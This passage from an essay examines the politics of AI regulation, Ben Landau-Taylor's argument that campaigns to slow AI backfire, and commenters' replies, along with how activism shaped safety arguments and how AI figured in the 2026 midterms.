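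The critics of regulation did better at the federal level. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the next month Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The industry wanted Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. At the midterms, the rival funds still disagreed mainly over whether a national law should override them. When the labs themselves called for restraint in September 2026, Trump responded with the voluntary White House Accord and a promise never to hold AI back.

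### Landau-Taylor's case against the campaign

Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer once close to the rationalists, judged the campaign for regulation more harshly. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that it could not work even if its premises about AI were true. In his view, if campaigners persuaded the American government that AI was the key to the future, the government would develop it for military use, as it had done with every powerful new technology for a century, and the same researchers would continue the same work for a new employer.

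He also denied that extra time would help. He thought American institutions had been getting steadily less competent, so that an Eisenhower administration would have handled AI better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If so, a ten-year delay would leave the decision to worse people. He thought people would do better to devote their careers to repairing the institutions, which would help whenever AGI arrived.

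His remaining argument was about the movement's record. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Karnofsky's organisation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor had asked two leading rationalists in 2013 whether raising the alarm might inspire people to build AI faster. Both thought it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already accused those who warned about AI of being among the industry's biggest champions.

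One LessWrong reader replied to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that most people who wanted to buy time wanted it for alignment research, which accumulates even while governments decline. Another estimated that the world spent $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a government that cared about both could multiply safety spending far more easily. A hundredfold increase would bring it to a twentieth of capabilities spending. A more pessimistic participant doubted that money was the obstacle, since the number of people working on alignment had already grown about a hundredfold without progress that impressed him. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a dangerous technology would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower progress would leave time to learn from them.

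The reply about alignment research answers the argument about institutions only if alignment research makes progress and somebody competent uses the results. Landau-Taylor's own advice has a similar weakness. Repairing a country's institutions takes decades, and he recommended it partly because he saw no reason to expect superintelligence soon. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement thought there was a reason to expect it soon.

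His history is more persuasive, and a PauseAI organiser who disputed much of the essay agreed that the history was broadly accurate. But nearly all of his examples come from the years when the community was befriending, funding and staffing the labs, so they count against trying to change the companies from inside at least as much as against opposing them. Landau-Taylor would say that both approaches made the same mistake of telling powerful people that AI is powerful.

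So far the government's behaviour only partly fits his prediction. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. But the campaigners had not persuaded the officials behind these policies that AI was dangerous. The officials mostly dismissed the fear of extinction, as did the investors they listened to. Private companies also still ran the leading labs in late 2026.

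One LessWrong commenter gave an explanation for the earlier silence that neither Alexander nor Grace had listed. He said the community had mostly stayed away from governments until two or three years before because it feared military use. Someone else had avoided writing about AI in public for a related reason, and consoled himself that he had at least not helped OpenAI to exist. Fear of military use is a reasonable motive for not alarming generals, and it fits the leaders' answers to Landau-Taylor in 2013. It doesn't explain why people hesitated to ask friends at DeepMind to stop, since DeepMind already knew AI was powerful.

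Another commenter thought Landau-Taylor had exaggerated how many policy groups were trying to slow AI. Apart from campaigners such as PauseAI, the commenter said, most wanted more openness from the labs, more safety research, slower progress in China, or preparations for a treaty. If that is right, much of the inaction Grace described in 2022 persisted nearly two years after the pause letter.

### What campaigning did to the arguments

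The reviewer who recalled the change of strategy had reservations about it. He wrote that much of the case for slowing AI now felt rhetorical to him and violated principles he cared about. He feared it was too late for a sane discussion of the downsides because the subject had moved into public debate. His complaint about arguments that would condemn most technology was part of the same worry.

The pause letter supports his complaint. Its signatories first asked whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and only then whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They also cited a well-known paper on the harms of language models, whose authors promptly objected that the letter distracted from present harms with imaginary future ones. The broad appeal attracted signatures, but it did not persuade the people who had already been raising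 concerns about present harms.

In 2023 an OpenAI employee described a related danger. He imagined one future in which safety people stay fascinated by the technical problem, and another in which they become activists, compete to be the most pessimistic, and attack useful research because it makes the labs look responsible. He compared the second group to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and admitted he was caricaturing both groups. A critic replied that the comparison could also favor the activists, since environmentalists had moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology, while researchers who avoid politics might make steady progress and still be too late.

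The evidence since then is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was narrower than the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, a demand that could not be made about trains. It has about 134,000 signatures, roughly four times as many as the pause letter. But in March 2026 the institute published another declaration, from a broad coalition, that returned to the replacement of workers and the concentration of power. On LessWrong, the member who posted Landau-Taylor's essay strongly disagreed with much of it but still urged others to look for improvements it suggested, so at least some people could campaign while listening to critics.

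The reviewer's worry became more practical after the midterms. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Several winning Democrats had campaigned against data centres, which many voters blamed for higher electricity bills. Colorado's AI law, whose co-author won a seat in Congress, deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Politicians who owe their seats to these concerns could satisfy their voters by making the companies pay for their own power stations, and the labs could go on training larger models. But if enough towns refuse data centres, the labs will have less computing power, whatever the towns' stated reasons.
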